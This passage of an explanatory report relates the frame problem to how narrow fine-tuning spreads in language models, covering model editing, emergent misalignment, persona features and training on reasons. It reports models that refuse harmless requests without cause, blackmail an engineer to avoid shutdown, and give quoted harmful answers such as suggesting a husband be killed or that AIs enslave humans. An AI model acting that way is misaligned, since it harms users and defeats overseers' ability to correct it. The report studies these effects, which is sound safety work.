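Shenfeld and colleagues wanted a measure they could take on the new task because nobody can test everything a model could do before. McCarthy had the same problem with listing unchanged facts. A single number avoids the need for such a list, but it predicts how much a model will forget, not which abilities it will lose, and the researchers don't know why it works. The relationship may also be weaker in other settings. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, which corresponds to about 27 percent of the variation.

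Forgetting is also only one kind of spillover. A model that mentions goblins in its answers could still do well on most benchmarks. In OpenAI's case, that habit began with a training reward.

### Traces on unrelated text

Fine-tuning can change how a model processes unrelated text without obviously changing its answers. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it reads. They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through each model before and after narrow fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations over the first few words or word fragments.

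They then turned this average difference into words, which often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. They also amplified the difference and added it to the model's activations while the model answered unrelated requests. When they asked a model trained on risky financial advice for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer began, "Triple the risk to make returns?"

The researchers gave this information to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. With five questions to the models, the agent identified the general subject in 91 percent of cases. An agent without the information did so in 39 percent of cases, even with 50 questions.

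Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can do better on those examples by always treating baking as likely, and no example penalizes it for that. When the researchers replaced the relevant part of the activations with the original model's, three fine-tuned models did worse on their training text. Two of them did better on ordinary text, as expected if they had overfit, but the third did slightly worse, perhaps because its activations had changed too much overall for a clean test.

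Adding one unrelated text for every ten training texts noticeably weakened the traces, and adding two for every one nearly removed them. But this also made the models learn less of the intended material, especially one small Llama model. The unrelated texts resemble the historical counterexample in the two-weight model, since they penalize having the habit switched on everywhere. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. The effect may therefore be much weaker in commercial assistants than in models that researchers fine-tune on one theme.

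### Accidental patterns in training data

Developers assemble broad training data from many narrow datasets, each meant to teach a particular behavior. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied the accidental patterns this creates. For example, when asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13."

They could trace such behavior in Tülu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, to its source because all the training data was public. Tülu 3 sometimes wrote computer code when a request used formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the data, and 85 percent of those uses were in one coding dataset. The model also sometimes claimed that Ai2 had made other companies' models. Only 220 of roughly 940,000 training prompts concerned its own identity.

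The best evidence that narrow training examples cause overgeneralization comes from questions about inventions. About 250 examples taught Tülu 3 to reject false premises, such as the idea that James Watt invented the airplane, but the model also denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues trained new versions, varying how many examples rejected false inventions and how many accepted true ones. Removing the rejections or adding acceptances reduced the false denials, while the models still rejected more than 90 percent of false claims.

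The 250 examples belonged to a dataset of about 11,000 that trained the model to push back against users. Leaving out the whole dataset also made the model reject true facts less often. That looks a little like a ramification, in which training raises the model's general tendency to contradict people, which then affects its answers to questions about inventions.

The false denials are harder to classify as a failure of qualification or of persistence. If the instruction was "reject false claims about inventions", it clearly excluded the claim about Franklin, so persistence failed. If it was "reject claims of this form", it covered that claim and lacked an exception. Ai2 gave the model examples rather than a written instruction, and the examples fit both versions. The distinction mostly disappears without a written instruction because it depends on the wording.

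Murray and colleagues also built a tool that searches for misplaced behaviors by repeatedly refining the prompts that produce them. It found many in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. When it searched for unjustified refusals, all 75 final results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 qualified, compared with only 1 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures reflect how easily the tool could find failures, not how often users encountered them.

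### When a change should spread

Research on model editing, which changes particular facts a model has learned, shows why perfect inertia would be a mistake. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), researchers have traditionally checked that an edited model gives the new answer, even when the question is reworded, and that unrelated answers stay the same. *ALOE* (2026) divides the task into what to change (the "write problem") and where the change should act (the "address problem"). If an edit changes a person's birthplace, the model should give the new one however the question is worded, but its answer about the person's employer should stay the same. The address problem is close to what this report calls scope.

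Some other facts should change, however. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) note that when the footballer Lionel Messi moves to a new team, his league and country of residence may change too. Their benchmark has four tests of whether the consequences of an edit follow and two of whether other facts stay the same. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records should change too, because Prince founded it. His mother and existing siblings should stay the same.

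To write the tests, the researchers listed by hand which relations depend on which. Changing someone's mother, for instance, can change that person's siblings, aunts and uncles. They assumed that an edit should leave relations missing from the list unchanged. This is essentially Reiter's completeness assumption, although they don't present it that way. The approach was feasible because they used only 54 kinds of relation. They note that it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect.

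Methods that edited the weights averaged 38 to 66 percent across the tests, on models that are now very old. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better, by 29 percentage points for one Llama model. A model that reads the fact can reason about its consequences, while an edit to the weights has to produce each consequence some other way.

Gradient similarity helps explain which related facts update when a model is edited to change one fact. In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) edited models to treat the actor Leonardo DiCaprio as a Syrian citizen, which should make Arabic his language. Across many such edits, the similarity between the gradients of the edited fact and a related fact correlated with how well the related fact updated, with correlations as high as 0.85. But two statements can have similar gradients without one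 following from the other. The edited models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", and the gradients of the original and negated statements were very similar.

One result from Qin and colleagues fits the gradient account less well. They found no significant correlation between gradient similarity and the amount of change in facts that should have stayed the same, which is where spillover would occur. Their editing methods rewrite selected weights directly instead of taking ordinary training steps, so the formula may not apply. The evidence for the gradient account is therefore stronger for fine-tuning on refusals than for editing facts.

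Sometimes nobody knows what should follow from an edit. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) ask in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* what a model should conclude if it learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are from the same country. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. As in the story of the gun that unloads itself, several small changes fit the new information, and a rule to change as little as possible doesn't determine which one to make. They also point out that an edit is usually a statement without the source or conversation that would help a person interpret it.

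*EVEDIT* (2024) deals with part of this by defining an edit together with a "deduction anchor", the existing knowledge assumed to remain true. McCarthy also had to hold some facts fixed before he could minimize abnormality. In both cases, someone has to choose which facts to hold fixed.

Behavioral instructions also have consequences that the user wants but doesn't state. For example, someone who asks for formal emails to their boss probably wants fewer jokes in them.

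### Underspecification and shortcuts

Machine learning researchers already have explanations for most of these results that don't require the frame problem. One is underspecification: training examples often fit several rules equally well. Another is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that happened to accompany the right answers, such as the word "elucidate" in requests for code. Both explanations suggest adding examples that rule out the wrong rule, and this worked for the questions about inventions.

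Murray and colleagues think chunky training data differs from classic shortcut learning. In a typical shortcut problem, such as recognizing cows by the grass around them, everyone agrees on what the model should have used instead. Training data for assistants shows that a behavior should occur but rarely shows exactly when it should and shouldn't. They describe this problem of scope as underspecification and don't mention the frame problem.

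The frame problem adds a default that underspecification lacks. If the examples show only doctors, underspecification leaves open how the model should treat the delegates, whereas inertia means treating them as before. As long as developers know that a request is out of scope, they can use the original model's answer as a counterexample without knowing the right answer. C3PO does this without drawing on the logicians' work. The default also preserves the original model's faults. If the model already gave bad advice on tax forms, training on its old answers would teach it to keep doing so.

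The frame problem also comes with the idea of ramifications, which separates the further changes an action should cause from those it shouldn't. The concept of underspecification alone doesn't make this distinction, but model-editing researchers have made it in their own terms.

Underspecification and shortcuts are more useful than the three failure types for predicting where a behavior will spread, especially when combined with the gradient account. Gradient similarity suggests which harmless requests a model will refuse, and word counts in the training data suggest which requests will produce unwanted code. The three failure types don't give predictions this specific, and they are hard to tell apart when applied to training examples. So far, the comparison with the frame problem has added less to the study of fine-tuning than to that of prompts. Shortcuts explain less when the new behavior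 shares no obvious feature with the training examples, as when a model trained to write insecure code starts giving harmful answers in ordinary conversation.

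## Emergent misalignment

Training a model to write insecure code can also change its advice about marriage. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe this effect in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* and call it emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behavior that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Shortcuts and shared vocabulary can't easily explain it. It is the most promising candidate so far for a ramification, because the training seems to change an underlying trait, which in turn seems to change behavior unrelated to code.

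### Insecure code and its controls

The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asks for help with a program, and the assistant answers with code that contains a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. In one example, a function that copies a file also lets everyone on the computer change the copy. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in more than 80 percent of new coding tasks.

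They then asked the fine-tuned model eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A GPT-4o judge scored the answers for harm and coherence. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. The figure was about 50 percent with the newer GPT-4.1. In one answer, a model told a user who was fed up with their husband that having him killed could be a fresh start. In others, models claimed that AIs should enslave humans.

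Three controls narrow down the cause.

| What the assistant does in training | What the user asks for in training | Effect on unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Writes insecure code without saying so | Ordinary help with code | 20 percent misaligned answers |
| Writes secure code | Ordinary help with code | Nothing similar |
| Complies with harmful requests | Something harmful | Nothing similar |
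| Writes the same insecure code | Insecure code, for a legitimate purpose such as teaching | Nothing similar |

The secure-code control shows that training on code isn't enough to cause emergent misalignment. A "jailbroken" model, trained to comply with harmful requests, complied with them but didn't volunteer harm the way the insecure-code model did. The insecure-code model still refused most openly harmful requests but gave terrible advice to people who had asked for nothing harmful.

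The stated-purpose control changes only the user's request and keeps the assistant's insecure code word for word. With this change, the spread mostly disappears. Betley and colleagues infer that the assistant's apparent intent during training matters, not just the content of its answers.

The misaligned behavior spreads widely, but it is more common when requests resemble the training data. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers more often when the researchers asked it to answer in Python strings or in JSON, a common data format. The Python format had this effect on every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o to continue lists of numbers, using continuations from a model instructed to be evil. The trained model gave misaligned answers most often when a question had the same structure as the training examples.

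Safety training doesn't seem to be the cause, since the effect also appeared in a model that had received only its initial training on text. Stopping training early doesn't seem to prevent the effect either. In an open Qwen model, the ability to write insecure code and the rate of misaligned answers both kept increasing during training, and at no point had the model learned only to write insecure code.

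### Old birds and Israeli dishes

Harmless training examples can also make behavior spread like this. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asks for a bird species and the assistant gives a 19th-century name that people no longer use. The examples contain no dates or history. Afterward, the model often behaved as if it were still the 19th century. When asked how many states the US has, it answered 38, and it cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

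A similar set of examples used the old German names of cities that are now in Poland or Czechia. The model then behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s.

In a third experiment, the model learned to name only Israeli foods when a user asked for a dish. It then gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. When the researchers checked which of the model's internal features had become more active, they found features related to Israel in general but not to Israeli food. This suggests that the food examples had changed something broader, which the political answers also depended on.

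A developer who wanted a chatbot for an Israeli restaurant might write very similar examples. Reviewers would find no harmful content in them, and the chatbot's menu suggestions would seem fine to anyone who checked.

### Why the broad persona wins

Betley, Cocola and colleagues explain the bird experiment in terms of personas. A persona in their sense needn't be a single coherent character. It can be a loose set of behaviors that share an assumption, in this case that it is the 19th century. Their explanation compares personas using Bayes' rule:

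```
P(persona | examples)   is proportional to   P(examples | persona) × P(persona)
```

The first term on the right is the likelihood, or how probable the training examples are if the assistant has that persona. The second is the prior, or how readily the model would adopt the persona before it has learned from any examples.

A modern assistant would hardly ever answer with only archaic bird names, so the examples have a very low likelihood under the modern persona. They have a high likelihood under a 19th-century persona, and an equally high one under a third persona that is modern on every subject except birds. Because each of the 208 examples is a request for a bird, these last two personas make identical predictions about them, and only the prior can favor one over the other, no matter how much of this data there is.

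Suppose, for example, that the modern persona starts with a probability of 98.9 percent, the 19th-century persona with 1 percent, and the birds-only persona with 0.1 percent. Suppose also that the modern persona gives an archaic name 1 percent of the time, and the other two do so 50 percent of the time.

| Archaic names seen | Modern | 19th-century | 19th-century about birds only |
|---|---|---|---|
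| 0 | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 64.3% | 32.5% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 87.8% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 90.8% | 9.1% |

The probability of the modern persona drops sharply within three examples. The 19th-century persona starts out ten times as probable as the birds-only one, so it stays ten times as probable throughout.

Betley, Cocola and colleagues suggest that the prior favors the broad persona because GPT-4.1's initial training data included many texts by 19th-century speakers, and none by anyone who sounds Victorian only when naming birds. Fine-tuning on so few examples also changes the model little, so it mostly has to rely on what it already represents. They cite related evidence from other researchers, who trained models on bad medical advice. A model that gave bad advice only about medicine needed larger changes to its weights than a broadly misaligned one that fit the training data equally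 well.

Inertia would lead one to expect the opposite. The birds-only persona changes far fewer behaviors, since it leaves everything except birds as it was, but the broad change may require a smaller change to the weights. Fodor's fridgeons raised the same difficulty about what counts as a single change. The difficulty matters in practice because training that changes a model as little as possible by one measure can change it a great deal by another.

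The same reasoning applies to the stated-purpose control. An assistant that slips security flaws into code for an unsuspecting user is probably careless or malicious, so a helpful assistant would be unlikely to produce those examples. But a helpful assistant would write flawed code for a user who asks for it to prepare a class, so training on those examples should do little to shift the model toward another persona.

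Bayes' rule also suggests a repair. Continuing with the invented figures, suppose the next training example is an ordinary answer that the US has 50 states. The modern and birds-only personas would give that answer 99 percent of the time, and the 19th-century persona 1 percent. This one example raises the probability of the birds-only persona from 9 to 90 percent. It works like a frame axiom, although a real model would need many more such examples.

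Betley, Cocola and colleagues describe their account as post hoc. They say they have no general theory to predict how a model will generalize from a given dataset, and they think one may be hard to find. In their account, generalization depends mostly on the model's prior over personas, which nobody can yet measure in advance.

### Looking for the persona inside the model

If a persona explains the spread, the model's activations should contain some trace of it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for one in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into separate features (2.1 million in this case), some of which people can interpret. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, then looked for features that had become more active on unrelated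 questions.

They then turned features up or down to see what each one did. Ten had an especially strong influence on misaligned answers. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on text such as quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and turning it down suppressed them in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine are related to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

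Other evidence came from OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model. After training that rewarded wrong answers, it sometimes referred in its reasoning to another persona, such as a "bad boy persona". A reward also carries much less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues suggest that broad misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

The misbehavior varies with the training data, so the idea of one evil character is too simple. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention wanting control or to violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. OpenAI's follow-up paper, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that some features also become less active, and that turning these back up can realign the model. The training seems to weaken the usual assistant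 character as well as strengthen harmful ones.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated much of this on four open models and asked where the features come from. They searched a million web documents for the ones that most activated the features causing misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. They used these documents as a stand-in because the models' real training data isn't public.

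Fine-tuning on such stories did not reliably bring out the persona, which is surprising if they are its source. But training did cause misalignment when Vetter and colleagues had a language model turn the same material into requests and answers. So the effect also depended on something about the question-and-answer form, or about text written by a model. One possibility is that the model treats answers written in the assistant's place as examples of how the assistant behaves, which it wouldn't do with a story about a villain.

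Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and the most upvoted answers also caused it, to a lesser degree. This result is harder to reconcile with the idea that the model infers a malicious author, because a popular chemistry answer doesn't suggest one. Some of the misalignment may come from the model forgetting its earlier safety training, which any fine-tuning can cause.

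### Where the boundary falls

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the training data includes counterexamples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth were for fish or seafood, and each of these contained a poisonous ingredient. The rest were ordinary recipes without fish. They then asked the model eight general questions, each in a plain version and in a version related to fish or the sea.

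| Topic of the question | Plain version | Sea-related version |
|---|---|---|
| Being bored on a trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| Making money quickly | 0% | 4.3% |
| Choosing historical figures for a dinner party | 0% | 1.4% |

The model gave no misaligned answers to the plain questions, and its score on a standard test of truthfulness didn't fall, so the ordinary recipes had apparently limited the misalignment. The rule "put poison in fish recipes" fit the examples perfectly, but surprisingly, the model also gave misaligned answers to questions about fishing trips and maritime business, which have nothing to do with cooking.

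So the counterexamples limited when the model behaved harmfully more than they limited the kinds of harm it did, which still went beyond a single bad habit about fish.

Dubiński and colleagues found similar results with other remedies, including mixing bad examples with ordinary conversations, training on good examples afterward, and inoculation prompting, which adds a request or excuse for the bad behavior to the training prompt. Each could remove most or all misaligned answers to the usual questions, but models still gave some misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the training context.

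They also reexamined the stated-purpose control. On plain questions, GPT-4.1 trained on that data gave almost no misaligned answers, as in the original study. When the questions resembled the training requests, 7.1 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3 percent for GPT-4o. Stating a reason therefore limits the spread well but not always completely, and testing with plain questions alone can miss the misalignment that remains.

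Two studies from 2026 suggest that comparing activations could predict where such a boundary falls. Much as in the gradient account of spillover, requests that the model processes similarly should change together.

Before fine-tuning a model, Zhang and colleagues measured how much each test prompt's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, they measured how closely the change in each test prompt's activations could be reconstructed from the changes in the training prompts' activations. In a middle layer, the overlap explained about 84 percent of the variation in this second measure, compared with about 3 percent for overlap with random directions. In the last layer, the overlap with the training prompts explained only 26 percent.

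That result concerns changes in activations, which may not lead to harmful answers. In a separate analysis, the model's activations on test prompts before fine-tuning partly predicted how harmful or misaligned its later answers were, explaining between 20 and 50 percent of the variation. The evidence comes only from Qwen models and one efficient fine-tuning method.

In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) asked which prompts bring back a behavior that inoculation prompting had suppressed. Prompts that produced activations similar to those in training were more likely to do so. For misaligned answers, the rank correlation between activation similarity and re-elicitation was 0.89 in a smaller model and 0.77 in a larger one, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlations for text similarity were lower, at 0.67 and 0.51.

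The difference was greater for a harmless habit, writing in capital letters. Similarity in activations had a correlation of at least 0.90 with the return of the habit, while similarity in text had a slightly negative correlation. Two prompts that look unrelated to a person can produce similar activations in the model. The study is correlational, though, and Kwon and colleagues chose the layer where the relationship was strongest, so the figures may somewhat overstate it.

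### How broad is "broad"?

The best-known figure, misaligned answers 20 percent of the time for GPT-4o, comes from eight questions that the researchers selected. The 2025 version of the study also used a larger set of questions, fixed in advance, and on these the insecure-code model gave misaligned answers only 5.7 percent of the time. The jailbroken model, one of the controls, had almost the same rate, 5.2 percent. The headline result is real, but an average unrelated question brings out much less misalignment than those eight do.

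Later experiments with bad medical or financial advice got higher rates of misalignment from small models. One can object that the misaligned behavior in these experiments is closer to the training data. Going from bad advice about vitamins to bad advice about money changes the subject, but the model is still giving a person advice in ordinary English. Going from writing code to answering questions about marriage is a bigger jump, and the effect is usually weaker there.

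Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured the spread more systematically. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested for eight kinds of bad behavior, leaving out test items on the same subject as the training data. They scored each change as a share of how much worse the model could have become:

```
shift  =  (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)
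```

If a model gave deceptive answers 60 percent of the time before fine-tuning and 77 percent after it, the shift would be 0.17 / 0.40, or about 0.43.

The shift, averaged over all datasets and behaviors, ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least. This may not mean newer models are safer, because Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design and the fine-tuning method left much of it untouched. Ministral-3-14B also lost some general ability, which could explain part of its high score.

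Surprisingly, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions across the eight models, though it shifted discrimination by 0.18. Domingues and colleagues also found that models with the same rate on the eight questions often differed in what had gone wrong. In 68 percent of such pairs, at least one behavior differed by more than 0.20. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

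In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternately trained a Qwen model on bad and good financial advice. At first, 40 good examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and further bad advice didn't bring it back. Then they noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the lengths were similar, bad advice could make the model misaligned again, and much of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared.

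A change that depends on the length of the answers is probably not just a change of character. This is a reason for some caution about an encouraging result from Wang and colleagues, who found that 120 examples of secure code were enough to realign GPT-4o. Their data was different, so the objection doesn't refute their result.

### Testing the ramification reading

The researchers explain their results with personas and don't need the frame problem. Reading the results as ramifications is an interpretation, and these experiments can test its predictions. If a cluster of changes depends on one trait, changing that trait should change the whole cluster.

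This fits better here than it did for the goblins. OpenAI never showed that its models had become more whimsical in general, but researchers studying emergent misalignment found features they could turn down to make misaligned answers rarer in models trained on quite different kinds of bad advice. By Sperber and Wilson's standard, the toxic persona is worth treating as a trait because other things follow from it. The differences between datasets show that there are several such traits, so the cluster varies.

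The results fit less well with another prediction, that exceptions should do almost nothing to stop a ramification because they leave the trait unchanged. Ordinary recipes did leave the trait in place, as the sea-related questions showed, but they also eliminated misaligned answers to plain questions.

The indirect effects also have a different source in language models than in logic. In logic, they follow from constraints that someone has written down, such as the rule that a block is clear when nothing is on it. An old name for a bird does not imply that the US has 38 states, and the model links the two only because they appeared together in the texts it learned from. Such an association can vary in strength and can be false of the present world, and nobody wrote it down. McIlraith could compute the ramifications of an action from her constraints, but a developer mostly has to train the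 model and then check how its behavior has changed.

The stated-purpose control shows that the same insecure code has different indirect effects when it suggests a different motive. In a logical description, by contrast, the indirect effects of lifting a block don't depend on why the robot lifted it. A logician could account for motive by treating "write flawed code for a class" and "write flawed code for an unsuspecting user" as separate actions, but that requires knowing beforehand that the motive matters, and anyone who knew that would already have predicted the result.

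According to the persona account, the model first infers what sort of speaker would produce the training examples, then predicts how that speaker would answer other questions. Ramification in the logicians' sense covers only the second step. The first step is closer to inferring a cause from evidence, and most of the surprises come from it.

One recent experiment comes close to changing the constraints directly. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents that discuss a specification (a description of how the model should behave), then fine-tuned them on examples of good behavior. The documents let the developers supply some of the background themselves. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed. Similarly, in logic, the same action has different indirect effects under different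 constraints.

### Training on reasons

If models infer a character from narrow examples, developers could try to make sure they infer a good one. Anthropic argues for this in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Claude should behave and why. Anthropic generally prefers explaining values and cultivating judgment to giving strict rules, though it keeps a few absolute prohibitions.

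Part of their argument is about how rules generalize. If a model learns to always recommend professional help when someone brings up an emotional subject, even when that doesn't serve the person, it may come to treat itself as something that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. That trait could affect everything else it does. This is an argument about ramifications, though it doesn't use that term, because the concern is what following the rule implies, even if the rule works well enough in conversations about feelings.

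The stated-purpose control offers some support, since a reason in the user's request changed how far the same behavior spread. But that was a reason for doing something that otherwise looked bad, so it doesn't follow that reasons help good behavior spread.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) tested this more directly on older Claude models. Earlier research had found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Training a model on scenarios like those in the test improved its score but not its behavior in separate audits. According to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*, such training also makes the test less useful as a warning.

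Training the model to advise users facing ethical dilemmas worked better. It cut the model's own misbehavior on the test to about zero, even though the user, not the AI, faced the dilemma in training. Documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well also helped.

A summary in Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training on good responses to the blackmail scenario lowered the rate of blackmail from 22 to 15 percent, and to 3 percent when the responses also included ethical deliberation. Training on advice about dilemmas worked as well as training on data that imitated the test, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The comparison between responses with and without deliberation is better evidence that teaching reasons helps, because the responses were otherwise the same. The advice data also differed in subject and setting, so its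 success could be partly due to variety.

OpenAI has had less success with a related method, which trains a model on documents about aligned or misaligned AIs. In early results from *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, documents about misaligned AIs made the model behave worse in situations similar to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. On more realistic tests, the kind of document made little difference.

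Training on 208 archaic bird names can make a model respond as if it were in another century, while training on blackmail scenarios improves the model's score on the test but not its behavior in separate audits. The Bayesian account may explain the difference, though no one has tested it. On this account, a modern assistant is very unlikely to use archaic bird names, so training on them forces a change of persona. The existing assistant is already likely to give a kind and honest answer, so training on one changes the model little. An assistant that is kind and honest only in that sort of conversation is just as likely to give that answer, so the training does even less to change behavior everywhere. Explaining why the answer is right might help because an explanation mentions considerations that apply in other conversations too.
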